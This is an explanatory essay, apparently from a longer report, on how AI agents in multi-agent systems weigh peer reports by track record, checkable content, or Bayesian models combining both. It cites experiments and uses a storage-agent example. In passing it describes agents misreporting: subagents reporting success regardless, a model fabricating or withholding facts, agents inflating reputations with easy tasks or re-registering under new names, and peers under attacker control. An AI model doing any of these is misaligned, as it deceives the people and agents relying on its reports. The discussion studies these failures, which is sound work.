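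In a second test, both peers were wrong in the final round. Accuracy fell to 48.7 per cent with reasoning and 5.4 per cent without it, well below the model's accuracy alone.

Their remedy, Epistemic Context Learning, splits the task into two stages:

1. The model sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer's reliability. It does not yet see the current question or answers, so it cannot let a persuasive answer influence the profile.
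2. The model sees the profile, the current question and the current answers, but no longer the raw history, and gives its own answer.

In one version, the model must end the first stage by naming the most trustworthy peer, and training rewards it for naming the right one. This raised Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on Math500 from 86.5 to 100 per cent. The reward helped only when the stages were separate. When the model saw everything at once, the same reward lowered accuracy from 86.5 to 75.7 per cent, because the model guessed the reliable peer from the current answers.

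The history contains the old questions and the peers' answers, but not the correct answers, so the model has to grade its peers itself. Trust in the source therefore depends on earlier judgements of content. The method can still help, because a model that can grade only two or three of the five old questions may learn from them which peer to believe on a new question it cannot answer. It helps less when the old questions are also too hard. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the trained Qwen 3-4B identified the reliable peer among four only about half the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

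The main experiments used four peers and questions from GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. In the adversarial setting, one peer was always right and three argued persuasively for wrong answers. Qwen 3-4B with the two-stage method reached 90.0 per cent on MMLU-Pro in this setting when it could read the peers' reasoning. A model about eight times its size, given the current answers but no history, reached 81.1 per cent. In the natural setting, where the peers were four different models trying to answer correctly, the gains were smaller and sometimes negative. The test sets had only 90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA, so one GPQA question changes the score by 2.5 percentage points.

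Zhou and colleagues also tested the two-stage method with swapped peers. These are the percentages of correct answers on MMLU-Pro in the adversarial setting, with final answers only and a free-form profile:

| Model | Working alone | Peers' answers, no history | Two-stage method | Two-stage method, peers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B (trained) | 70.0 | 70.0 | 85.6 | 62.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 92.2 | 52.2 |
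| GPT-5-mini | 80.0 | 84.4 | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6 | 84.4 | 96.7 | 46.7 |

Zhou and colleagues reasonably take the drops as confirmation that the models now use the history. But the drops also show the harm of trusting a source that has changed. After the swap, three of the four models did worse than they would have done alone, Gemini 3 Flash by almost 39 points. GPT-5-mini lost little from the swap, but it had also gained little from the method.

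The method also usually lowered accuracy when all the peers were wrong. On GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.5 per cent in these cases without history, and 35.0 per cent when it first named the peer it considered most trustworthy. Giving it its own independent reasoning as an extra input raised this to 55.0 per cent. Zhou and colleagues warn that agents may rely too heavily on peers that were once reliable but later fail or come under an attacker's control.

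Knowing whom to ask may not be enough either. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain in Answer Accuracy* (2026), Chu, Joseph and colleagues gave each of six agents one passage of text. Only two of the passages helped answer the question, and the agents did not know who had them. In each of three rounds, every agent read one agent's previous answer and revised its own. Agents that kept their records from 40 earlier questions consulted other agents that had useful passages 4 to 5 percentage points more often than agents that started afresh. Their final answers showed no clear improvement. The estimated change was −1.26 points for one model and +0.23 for the other, and both confidence intervals included zero.

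### Outdated, narrow and missing records

The swapped peers are an extreme case of what can happen when a developer updates a model. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes a test for whether an update matters. An operator first runs the same agent in two separate sessions to measure how much its behaviour normally varies, then replaces the underlying model and keeps everything else the same. If the behaviour now differs by more than the normal variation, the old record no longer describes the agent. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* proposes a stricter rule, in which any change of version cancels the earlier evidence and requires a new validation, but both methods work only if someone notices the update.

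An outdated record may do less harm if the agent keeps learning. Chu and colleagues also moved the useful passages to different agents after the first 40 questions. They estimated that this lowered the value of the old records by 1.38 points, but the interval ran from −3.50 to +0.73, so the records may have done no extra harm. Their agents chose peers with a program that received feedback based on the correct answer after every revision. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, the peers changed on the question that counted, so the model had no chance to adjust.

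*Σ-Mem* notes that an agent's record in one subject, such as mathematics, may also fail to predict its reliability in another, such as finding facts in documents. Zhou and colleagues' adversarial experiments could not reveal this, because the reliable peer was right about everything.

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a scoring system that addresses all three problems. It keeps a separate score for each agent in each subject, equal to the share of its reports that proved correct. An agent new to a subject starts at 0.5, however well it has done in other subjects. If an agent stops reporting, the gap between its score and 0.5 halves every 30 days, so a score of 0.99 falls to about 0.75 after a month. For high-stakes decisions, the system uses the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval, which gives lower scores to agents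 with short records. Five correct reports out of five count as only 0.57, while 199 out of 200 count as 0.97.

These rules have drawbacks. Gradual decay barely adjusts a score for an update that happened yesterday, and strict separation by subject discards evidence when two subjects are similar. The neutral start also gives an agent whose score has fallen below 0.5 a reason to return under a new name.

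An agent may have no record of its own dealings with a newcomer, but other agents may have dealt with it before. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* proposes that agents from different organisations pool their experience. Because some contributors may be dishonest, the proposal limits the effect of any single observation and requires corroboration before a confident judgement. Goldman's point about blind followers applies here too, because ten agents that repeat one agent's complaint add no new evidence.

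Under graduated authority, an agent that nobody has dealt with can start with small, supervised tasks and earn larger ones. But *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work. A perfect record of copying small log files, for example, does not show that an agent can copy the company's database.

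## The case for judging by content

When an agent has copied a database, another agent can check whether the copy is accurate by comparing it with the original. The result doesn't depend on the first agent's track record. People who favour judging by content want agents to rely on this kind of evidence whenever it is available.

Supporters of judging by content start from the fact that an argument is as good as its premises and steps, whoever states it. Suppose a subagent reports that a program crashes whenever a certain list is empty, because one line divides by the list's length. The orchestrator can read that line and run the program with an empty list. If it crashes, the subagent's record no longer matters, even if the subagent is a weak model that guessed.

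A source's track record can be misleading. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how the company's model Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem dating from 1859. By the end of November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had solved it with Claude, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). Anyone going by track records would have given the second attempt little chance, since no one had succeeded in more than 160 years and Claude had already failed, but a mathematician could judge it by checking the proof.

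Hardwig's layperson could not follow such a proof, but checking a result often takes far less skill and effort than producing it. A program can take hours to write and seconds to test. Finding the right quotation may mean reading a whole archive, but confirming its wording takes one search. Still, tests can miss a bug, and an accurate quotation can mislead out of context.

### Checking a factor of RSA-260

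On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI startup Cognition, posted 130 digits on X, followed by the words "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 is a 260-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. The company RSA published it in a list of challenge numbers in 1991, because the security of its encryption depends on how hard such numbers are to factor. As Hall explains in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* (2026), anyone can check Lu's claim by dividing RSA-260 by his number and seeing whether there is a remainder.

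*New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) prints both factors of RSA-260, so you can do a small part of the check by hand. The factors end in 581 and 379, and 581 × 379 = 220,199, so their product must end in 199, as RSA-260 does. A forger could easily make three digits match, but only real factors match all 260, and a computer can do the full multiplication in a fraction of a second.

If Lu's claim that a number is a factor is false, dividing by that number will leave a remainder, barring mistakes in the calculation. The likelihood ratio of an exact division therefore has no upper limit, and it doesn't depend on Lu's honesty or competence.

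Finding the factor was much harder than checking it, which anyone can do with one division. Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, reported that factoring the previous record number took about 2,700 core-years, the work of 2,700 processor cores for a year. Emmanuel Thomé, who was on the team that factored it, told Hall that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation, or about 8,000 core-years.

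Lu also claimed to have used only paper and pencil. Unlike the factor, this claim could not be checked, so readers have to decide whom to believe. Hall calls it dubious and perhaps a joke. Another Cognition engineer said the work might have taken seven months, with the help of computers. Hall guesses that Lu tried primes at random, but this is hardly possible, since there are more than 10^127 primes of that length.

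The same check works when an AI system did part of the work. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of a still larger number. Weis found them with Claude on 19 September. The factoring took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026). A reader who distrusts both Weis and Claude can still check the result by multiplying the factors.

In late November, a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave rise to a rumour that an AI company had found a much faster way to factor large numbers. Aaronson was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had important results about breaking codes, but he was trusting what he had heard and had not seen the work. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) rated the evidence as low on 29 November, because nobody had published a method or broken a key of realistic size. Readers had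 no factors to check by division, so they could only ask how well informed Aaronson and his unnamed sources were.

An agent can sometimes check a claim even when the details behind it are secret. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* describes how a Google team used one to announce a quantum attack on a common encryption system that needs fewer computing resources than earlier attacks. The proof shows that a circuit for the attack exists, but not how to build it.

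### Disclosure and cheap talk

A receiver can learn from evidence it can check, even when the sender would rather mislead it. Economists call a message a verifiable disclosure if it comes with such evidence, which the sender can withhold but not fake. They call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it.

Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 how disclosure can work between parties with opposed interests. Imagine five backup services whose backups restore successfully 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 per cent of the time. Customers know these five rates but not which service has which. Each service can prove its rate with test results or stay silent, and each wants customers to think its rate is high. The process then runs as follows:

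1. If all five stay silent, customers assume the average, 80. The services at 90 and 100 gain by publishing.
2. The average of the silent services is now 70, so the service at 80 publishes.
3. The average of the last two is 65, so the service at 70 publishes.
4. Only the worst service is still silent, and its silence gives it away.

Economists call this unravelling. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) notes that it works when evidence is cheap and reliable. If checks are costly or sometimes unavailable, silence is ambiguous, because the service may have no results to show.

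Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied cheap talk in 1982. Suppose a subagent knows how long its task needs, with every length from 0 to 100 minutes equally likely. The orchestrator wants to grant exactly that, but the subagent always wants 10 minutes more. If the orchestrator believed exact figures, the subagent would add 10 to each. If the orchestrator then subtracted 10, the subagent would add 20, and so on, so the orchestrator cannot rely on exact figures.

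The subagent can credibly report only whether the task needs less or more than 30 minutes. The orchestrator then grants 15 or 65 minutes, the middle of each range. A subagent that needs exactly 30 would like 40, which is 25 minutes from either grant, so it has no preference between the two reports. Subagents that need less prefer the smaller grant and those that need more prefer the larger, so both reports are honest. If the subagent wanted 25 extra minutes or more, no report could inform the orchestrator. If it wanted no extra time, it could credibly report the exact figure.

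The class of an agent's message depends partly on the receiver's access and tools:

| Message from a peer | What the receiver can do | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A factor, a formal proof, or code with tests | Run the check itself | Disclosure |
| A quotation with its location | Look it up | Disclosure |
| "The backup has completed" | Read the new copy, if it has access | Disclosure with access, cheap talk without |
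| "I found no security holes" | Repeat part of the search | Mostly cheap talk |
| "I was careful" or "I am 95 per cent sure" | Nothing, at least for now | Cheap talk |

Cheap talk can still be useful between agents that work for the same operator towards the same goal. But a subagent trained to get its work accepted may prefer to report success whether or not it succeeded. If the sender stakes money or reputation on a claim, it risks losing that stake by lying, so the message is no longer pure cheap talk.

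Mahmud and colleagues tested language models in a game that mixes both classes. A sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and benefits if the receiver overestimates some of them. The receiver can verify up to half of the facts but has a limited number of checks. The researchers also had Grok 4.1 Fast send messages to GPT-5-mini in two extreme versions of the game. In the cheap-talk version, Grok could make any claim without penalty, and GPT-5-mini could check none of them. In the disclosure version, GPT-5-mini saw the true value of every fact Grok chose to reveal.

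GPT-5-mini judged the facts most accurately under disclosure and least accurately under cheap talk. Grok made up and exaggerated facts far more under cheap talk. Under disclosure, it mostly stopped making things up and instead left out unfavourable facts. These results fit the economic theory of cheap talk but only partly fit the theory of disclosure, since full unravelling would have left Grok little to gain by leaving facts out. The comparison covers only one pair of models.

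An agent that judges by content still has to choose which content to check, because more checking was not always better. With 12 facts, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini were equally accurate as receivers, each scoring 0.83. But checking lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 1.03 and GPT-5-mini's by only 0.28, leaving net scores of −0.20 and 0.56, respectively.

### Debate without names

Agents can also compare arguments they have no tool to verify. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tests whether agents do this better without knowing whose argument is whose. In the main experiments, five copies of one model answer a question, then each reads another copy's answer next to its own and answers again. The standard prompt tells each copy which answer is its own, while the anonymized prompt lists the two answers in random order without attribution.

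Choi and colleagues looked at cases where an agent and its peer gave different answers. They define conformity as the share of these cases in which the agent switched to its peer's answer, and obstinacy as the share in which it repeated its own. Δ is conformity minus obstinacy. Because the agents are copies, neither answer is better on average, so Δ should be close to zero if who wrote each answer doesn't affect the agent's choice.

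Their model of the process is an identity-weighted Bayesian update. Each agent has a belief weight α for every possible answer, and it gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. After reading the two answers, it adds w(self) to its own earlier answer and w(peer) to its peer's. If T is the new total, then

Δ = [α(peer's answer) − α(own answer) + w(peer) − w(self)] ÷ T.

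The two α terms reflect what the agent already believed, and the two w terms reflect whose answer it was. Anonymization should make the w terms equal, so comparing the two prompts isolates the effect of the labels. This is the Identity Bias Coefficient:

IBC = Δ with labels − Δ without labels = [w(peer) − w(self)] ÷ T.

For example, suppose an agent has a weight of 6 on its own answer and 4 on its peer's, then adds 1 to its own and 5 to the peer's. The totals are 7 and 9, so the agent now leans towards the answer it first found less likely. If it had added 3 to each, the totals would be 9 and 7. Δ is 2/16 in the first case and −2/16 in the second, so the IBC is 0.25. A positive IBC means that the labels shift the agent towards its peer's answer, and a negative one means a shift towards its own.

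These are the coefficients for the first round of debate:

| Model | GPQA (hard science) | Professional medicine | HellaSwag (likely continuations) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.098 | 0.307 | 0.252 | 0.080 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.087 | −0.015 | 0.100 | −0.145 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.331 | 0.408 | 0.539 | 0.220 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.262 | 0.584 | 0.311 | 0.092 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.076 | 0.200 | 0.249 | 0.079 |

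Eighteen of the 20 coefficients are positive, so these models usually gave too much weight to the other agent. On the medical questions, Qwen-32B switched to its peer's answer in 80 per cent of disagreements when there were labels and 51 per cent when there were none. The coefficients grew in the second round.

Choi and colleagues' claim that anonymization eliminates identity bias is too strong for some of their results. On the medical questions, Llama-8B's Δ went from 0.151 to −0.157 after anonymization, so it leaned towards its own earlier answer about as much as it had previously leaned towards its peer's. Llama-8B may have recognised its own reasoning, or the mathematical model may not fit its behaviour well.

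Anonymization changed the bias but left accuracy largely the same. It made some harmful switches rarer. On the medical questions, Qwen-32B abandoned a right answer for a peer's wrong one 64.3 per cent less often, and it replaced a wrong answer with a peer's right one 14.9 per cent less often. But Choi and colleagues prove that expected accuracy does not rise in their model. If every copy has a 60 per cent chance of being right, on average 60 per cent of the added weight goes to the right answer, and the chance stays at 60 per cent. The same holds for unequal weights, so by this argument the original bias should not lower accuracy on average either.

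### Missing evidence, weak judges and lost names

Most reports between agents arrive without evidence, but a receiver can ask for some. For example, an orchestrator can require every subagent to return its tests with its code and an exact quotation with every factual claim. By Milgrom's reasoning, the orchestrator should be suspicious of a subagent that could easily attach evidence but doesn't.

Some claims cannot be backed by compact evidence. One factor proves that someone has factored RSA-260, but no similar number proves that a longer key is safe. Cook estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit key, the recommended minimum, would take about ten billion times as much effort as factoring RSA-260. That estimate assumes that nobody has a better algorithm, but the November rumour was that somebody does. Similarly, no short demonstration can confirm the claim "I found no security holes", though a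 single hole would refute it.

Judging by content also works less well when the judge is weak. A proof checker or a division gives the same result for every receiver, but an agent that judges by plausibility may approve a well-written mistake. Suppose it approves 90 per cent of correct answers and 70 per cent of fluent wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of its approval is 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3, so approval raises the probability that an answer is correct from 50 per cent to only 56 per cent. Zhou and colleagues' models had this problem and did badly when both peers reasoned plausibly towards wrong answers.

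Choi and colleagues examined five cases in which Llama-8B started with the right answer under both prompts but ended with a wrong one only in the anonymized debate. In four of them, the agent weighed the answers evenly and settled on a wrong one. Choi and colleagues blame the model's susceptibility to persuasive errors, not anonymity. This seems fair, but it means that the benefit of anonymity is limited by how well the agent can judge answers.

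Human experts face a milder version of the problem. Anthropic published two code-breaking results by Claude in July 2026. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that the results differed greatly in quality, but that specialists in the two areas might disagree with him. Some readers will need help to judge content even when all of it is public.

Finally, names can carry information about competence. Suppose two agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, one with a record of 90 per cent correct answers and the other 60 per cent. If they disagree, a reader who can't judge the answers and doesn't know who gave them can only guess. A reader who knows which agent gave which answer can choose the better agent's, which will be right about 86 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, against 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06).

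The debate experiments do not measure this loss. They mostly used equally good copies of a model, and the labels they removed distinguished only "self" from "peer". In one test, Choi and colleagues told some Qwen-7B agents to act as a doctor and others as a general assistant. Anonymization reduced conformity to both groups by a third. But both groups were about 80 per cent accurate on the medical questions, so the doctor label carried no useful information. Choi and colleagues accept that identity can be useful when it reflects differences in expertise.

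A receiving agent can use content alone to verify a factor of a number, a formal proof, the wording of a quotation or the result of a test, provided that it can run the check with tools it trusts. Content cannot settle claims about another agent's intentions, past events that left no trace, or forecasts that the receiver must act on before the outcome is known. Judging by content is also unreliable for arguments that the receiver lacks the skill to assess, even if all the evidence is there.

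The storage agent's two reports can be partly checked. If the agent can read both volumes, it can compare them to check the backup, although a full comparison may take about as long as the copying did. Checking a random sample is quicker. If 1 per cent of the blocks differ, a sample of 500 will include at least one of them more than 99 per cent of the time, but it would probably miss a single bad block among millions. The agent can also try to read the database to find out whether it is damaged. It is harder to check whether the damage is beyond repair, because a failed repair shows only that one method did not work, so the agent may have to rely on what its peer knows about repairing databases.

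## The case for weighing source and content together

Because a usually accurate source can be wrong and a surprising claim can be true, it seems natural to consider the source and the claim together. Hume gave a rule for this in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*. When someone reports a miracle, such as a dead man coming back to life, Hume asks whether it would be more miraculous for the event to have happened or for the testimony to be false. He would "always reject the greater miracle". Testimony can therefore establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous, and Hume thought no report of a miracle had ever met this standard.

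Miracles are the extreme case of a more general rule. As Langtry explains in *Hume on Testimony to the Miraculous*, Hume first discusses testimony about extraordinary events of any kind, and holds that the more unusual the event, the weaker the testimony is as evidence.

Hume's rule compares the probability of a true report with that of a false one. Suppose an event happens on one day in a million. A witness always reports it when it happens, but also reports it by mistake on one day in 10,000. Over a million days, the witness will make about one true report and 100 false ones. The witness is right on 99.99 per cent of days, but a report of the event is still about 99 per cent likely to be false.

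### The Bovens-Hartmann model

This calculation requires the witness's error rate, which an agent often doesn't know. It may have only a rough opinion of the source, and the report itself may be a reason to change that opinion. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, give a model for this situation. They wrote it for scientific instruments, but it works equally well for witnesses. It has three quantities:

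- h, the prior probability that the claim is true
- r, the agent's trust, meaning its probability that the source is reliable
- a, the chance that an unreliable source would make this report, whether or not the claim is true

In the model, a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable source answers at random. The agent doesn't know which kind it is dealing with. The effect of a report then follows in four steps:

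1. If the claim is true, a reliable source certainly makes the report, and an unreliable one makes it with chance a. So P(report if true) = r + (1 − r)a.
2. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source would make the report. So P(report if false) = (1 − r)a.
3. The total probability of the report is h[r + (1 − r)a] + (1 − h)(1 − r)a, which simplifies to hr + (1 − r)a. By Bayes' rule, the new belief in the claim is h[r + (1 − r)a] ÷ [hr + (1 − r)a].
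4. A reliable source makes the report only if the claim is true, which has probability hr. So the new trust is hr ÷ [hr + (1 − r)a].

Steps 1 and 2 give a likelihood ratio of 1 + r ÷ [(1 − r)a], which doesn't depend on h. If the agent has any trust in the source, the ratio is above 1, so the report raises belief in the claim, however implausible the claim is. But trust in the source rises only if h is greater than a, and falls if h is smaller.

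The two extremes of this model are going by source alone and ignoring the source. If r is 1, the agent believes any report completely. If r is 0, the report doesn't change the agent's own view of the claim.

### The storage agent's two reports

Suppose the storage agent's trust in its peer is 0.8, and an unreliable peer would make either report half the time, so a is 0.5. The report is then nine times as probable if the claim is true (0.9) as if it is false (0.1). Before hearing from the peer, the agent gives a probability of 0.9 to the backup having completed and 0.1 to the database being damaged beyond repair. The table shows how often the peer would make each report in 1,000 such situations:

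| | "The backup has completed" | "The database is damaged beyond repair" |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true, peer reliable | 720 | 80 |
| Claim true, peer unreliable | 90 | 10 |
| Claim false, peer reliable | 0 | 0 |
| Claim false, peer unreliable | 10 | 90 |
| Total reports | 820 | 180 |
| New belief in the claim | 810 ÷ 820 = 0.988 | 90 ÷ 180 = 0.50 |
| New trust in the peer | 720 ÷ 820 = 0.88 | 80 ÷ 180 = 0.44 |

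Both reports have a likelihood ratio of 9, but the agent should be nearly certain of the backup and undecided about the damage. By Hume's rule, the report of damage is an exact tie, since 90 of the 180 reports of damage would be true.

The odds that the backup exists are 81 to 1, so deleting the old volume without checking makes sense only if the harm from losing the database would be less than 81 times the benefit of the deletion.

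The agent can add its own checks to the same calculation. Suppose a damaged database fails to open 95 per cent of the time and a healthy one 5 per cent of the time. If the agent tries to open the database and fails, its belief that the database is damaged rises from 0.50 to 0.95, and its trust in the peer recovers from 0.44 to 0.84. If the database opens, belief falls to 0.05 and trust to 0.04.

So far, I have treated each report as if it were the only one.

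Because the same peer sent both reports, each one affects how much the agent should believe the other. The backup report raises the agent's trust in the peer, so its belief in the damage ends at 0.63 instead of 0.50. The damage report lowers that trust, so its belief in the backup falls from 0.988 to 0.96. This happens even if the two claims are otherwise unrelated.

The more an agent trusts a source, the less plausible a claim has to be before the agent can accept it. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, describe this trade-off in general terms. If the storage agent accepts a claim only at a probability of 0.95, and a is still 0.5, the model gives these minimum priors:

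| Trust in the source | Likelihood ratio of a report | Lowest prior at which the agent can accept the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 1,999 | 0.01 |

These figures hold only if the message really comes from the peer, so any chance of impersonation would make the report weaker evidence. A second peer's agreement would strengthen it, but only to the extent that the two peers' errors are independent.

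### What an unreliable source would say

A prior of 0.1 is far too high for a database that is damaged beyond repair. If the prior is 0.001, the report raises belief to only 0.009, and trust falls from 0.8 to 0.008. This seems too harsh, and it happens because setting a to 0.5 assumes that an unreliable peer would report a ruined database half the time. Most faulty programs would do something else, such as crash or report the wrong file size. If a is 0.01, belief and trust both end at about 0.29. The agent's estimate of a can therefore matter as much as its trust in the peer.

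The right value of a also depends on why the peer might be unreliable. An attacker who wants the agent to shut down the database would send this report, so a would be close to 1. If an unreliable subagent always reports success, a is 1 for a report of success, and with trust at 0.8 that report has a likelihood ratio of 5 instead of 9. Such a subagent would never report that its backup had failed, so if this is the only way it can be unreliable, a is 0 for a report of failure, and the agent can believe it.

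Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, treat a source's bias separately from its expertise. In their example, a politician defends a series of disastrous policies, all from the same party. If you tracked only reliability, you would expect the politician to be wrong again and criticize the party's next policy, even if you knew it was a success. But you would surely expect the politician to praise it, and the praise would be correct. In their model, an implausible claim makes a source seem both more biased and less expert, and a claim that goes against the source's bias is more persuasive. Their two experiments supported the model's predictions about how people revise their beliefs.

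Bovens and Hartmann assume that the truth of the claim and the reliability of the source are independent beforehand. This is reasonable for most claims, but it may fail for the storage agent. A disk fault or an intruder could corrupt both the database and the peer that reports on it. The agent would then need a model in which the damage to the database and the peer's unreliability have a common cause.

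### Evidence at second hand

A peer may pass on evidence instead of a conclusion, for example by reporting that the database failed to open. The agent then has to consider both how good the test is and whether the peer has reported it correctly. If the agent runs the test itself, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. If it only hears about the failure from the peer, the two probabilities become

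- P(report if damaged) = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86
- P(report if healthy) = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14

and the ratio drops to about 6. Even a perfect test would be worth only 9 at second hand. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, describe this as a levelling off: however strong the evidence, a partly reliable source can change a belief only so far. To get past the limit, the agent has to run the test itself or find a reason to trust the peer more.

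Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second piece of supporting evidence from the same source can lower belief. Suppose an agent thinks there is an even chance of an intruder in the system. An unusual login and an altered file are separate signs of one, each with a probability of 0.4 if there is an intruder and 0.1 if there isn't. A monitoring program has an even chance of being reliable, and if it is unreliable, it reports 90 per cent of the signs it looks for, whether or not they are there. When it reports the login, the agent's belief in an intruder rises from 0.50 to 0.57. When it also reports the altered file, the agent's belief falls to 0.54, because a program that finds everything it looks for is probably unreliable. An agent that added up the warnings without considering their source would have become more confident that there was an intruder.

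### Trust as a range of possibilities

Most real sources are neither perfect nor random. The philosopher Erik Olsson proposed a model that allows for this, and Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare it with the one by Bovens and Hartmann. In Olsson's model, a source has some chance x of telling the truth. A source with an x of 1 is always right, one with an x of 0.5 might as well flip a coin, and one with an x of 0 is a systematic liar. The agent doesn't know x, so it gives each possible value a weight, τ(x). If M is the average of x under these weights, a report that the claim is true has two effects:

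- new belief = Mh ÷ [Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h)]
- new τ(x) = old τ(x) × [xh + (1 − x)(1 − h)] ÷ [Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h)]

The first formula is Bayes' rule, with M as the chance that the source is right. The second gives more weight to the values of x that made the report more probable. M therefore changes by V(2h − 1) ÷ [Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h)], where V, the variance of x, measures how unsure the agent is about the source. Average trust rises if the agent already thought the claim more likely true than false, and it changes most when the agent knows little about the source.

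In the Bovens-Hartmann version of the storage example, the peer has a 90 per cent chance of reporting correctly, 80 per cent from being reliable and 10 per cent from lucky guesses. If M is also 0.9, the two models give the same beliefs about the backup and the damage, but they differ in how much the agent's opinion of the peer changes. The table compares the chance that the peer's next report is correct under the Bovens-Hartmann model and under Olsson's, with a short and a long track record. Both records start from equal weight on every x.

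| Model | Before | After the backup report | After the damage report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bovens-Hartmann | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Olsson, 8 of 8 earlier reports correct | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Olsson, 89 of 98 earlier reports correct | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Olsson's model seems better for a peer with a long record, since one odd report should hardly outweigh 98 earlier ones. It also handles occasional mistakes better. Suppose a peer says that a backup completed, then that the same backup didn't, then that it did. In the Bovens-Hartmann model, a reliable source could never do this, so trust falls to zero and belief returns to the prior. Olsson's model allows that the peer may have made just one mistake.

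The models also differ in how they handle liars. In Olsson's model, once M is below 0.5, a report counts as evidence for the opposite claim. In the Bovens-Hartmann model, a report is at worst uninformative. Allowing for liars is useful if an attacker may control a peer, but Merdes and colleagues warn that an agent may mistake an honest source for a liar and then treat every true report from it as evidence for a false claim.

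Merdes and colleagues also criticise a shortcut that researchers usually take with Olsson's model, in which an agent keeps only its latest belief and trust and applies each new report to those. After a report, the claim and the source's reliability are no longer independent, and separate numbers for belief and trust cannot record the connection. Suppose the storage agent's peer repeats that the database is damaged. In the Bovens-Hartmann model, a full calculation from both reports gives a belief of 0.65, but the shortcut gives 0.72. Merdes and colleagues doubt that real agents could remember every report and recalculate each time, though this is less of a problem for an AI agent with a message log. They also used simulations to test whether either model can discover who is reliable from messages alone.

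### Experiments with people

People also seem to consider source and content together, at least roughly. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students in Wales short dialogues in which one person tries to convince another of a claim, such as that a drug is safe. The speaker cited either one experiment or fifty that had found no side effects, and had read about this in either the journal *Science* or a circular email from excitingnews@wowee.com. The students rated how convinced the listener should be, from 0 to 10.

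Both the source and the amount of evidence made a large difference. Strong evidence from a good source was also more convincing than the two separate effects would suggest. This extra effect was statistically significant but much smaller than the other two.

In a second experiment, 120 undergraduates rated their own belief that an energy drink called FIZZ would give them energy, before and after reading an argument for it. The argument came from either a consumer watchdog or the same dubious email address. The argument cited test results, quoted satisfied athletes, or praised only the drink's bubbles. The source made a significant difference only when the argument quoted athletes. Even when the watchdog cited test results, average belief rose to only 7.6 out of 10, which may be an example of levelling off.

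Hahn and colleagues conclude that people multiply the effects of source and content, as Bayes' rule requires, instead of adding them. Their results fit this conclusion but support it only weakly. The Bayesian prediction was flexible, because a better source can make either more or less difference when the evidence is strong, depending on how strongly people already believe the claim. Other rules for combining source and content could also produce results like these.

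Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether content also affects trust. Participants read claims such as "One of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium", or a more expected version that recommended plenty to drink. The speaker was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Some participants rated the claim before and after learning who had made it, and others rated the speaker's reliability before and after reading the claim. These are the average changes on a scale from 0 to 10:

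| | First study (99 and 131 people) | Repeat (79 and 79 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, after a reliable speaker | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Belief, after an unreliable speaker | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Trust, after an expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Trust, after an unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

The last result in the repeat was inconclusive, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.64 to +0.22, possibly because these participants did not find the unexpected claims very unexpected. They rated them 4.3 out of 10 on average beforehand, compared with 3.0 in the first study. Both models predict little change in trust when a claim is almost as likely to be true as false.

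A third experiment, with 416 people, left out any mention of reliability. Participants read that a speaker had made an expected or an unexpected claim, then rated a neutral claim by the same speaker, such as that a new medicine can prevent heart attacks. The neutral claim scored 0.64 points higher after an expected claim than after an unexpected one. People had apparently adjusted their trust in the speaker unprompted, without learning whether the first claim was true.

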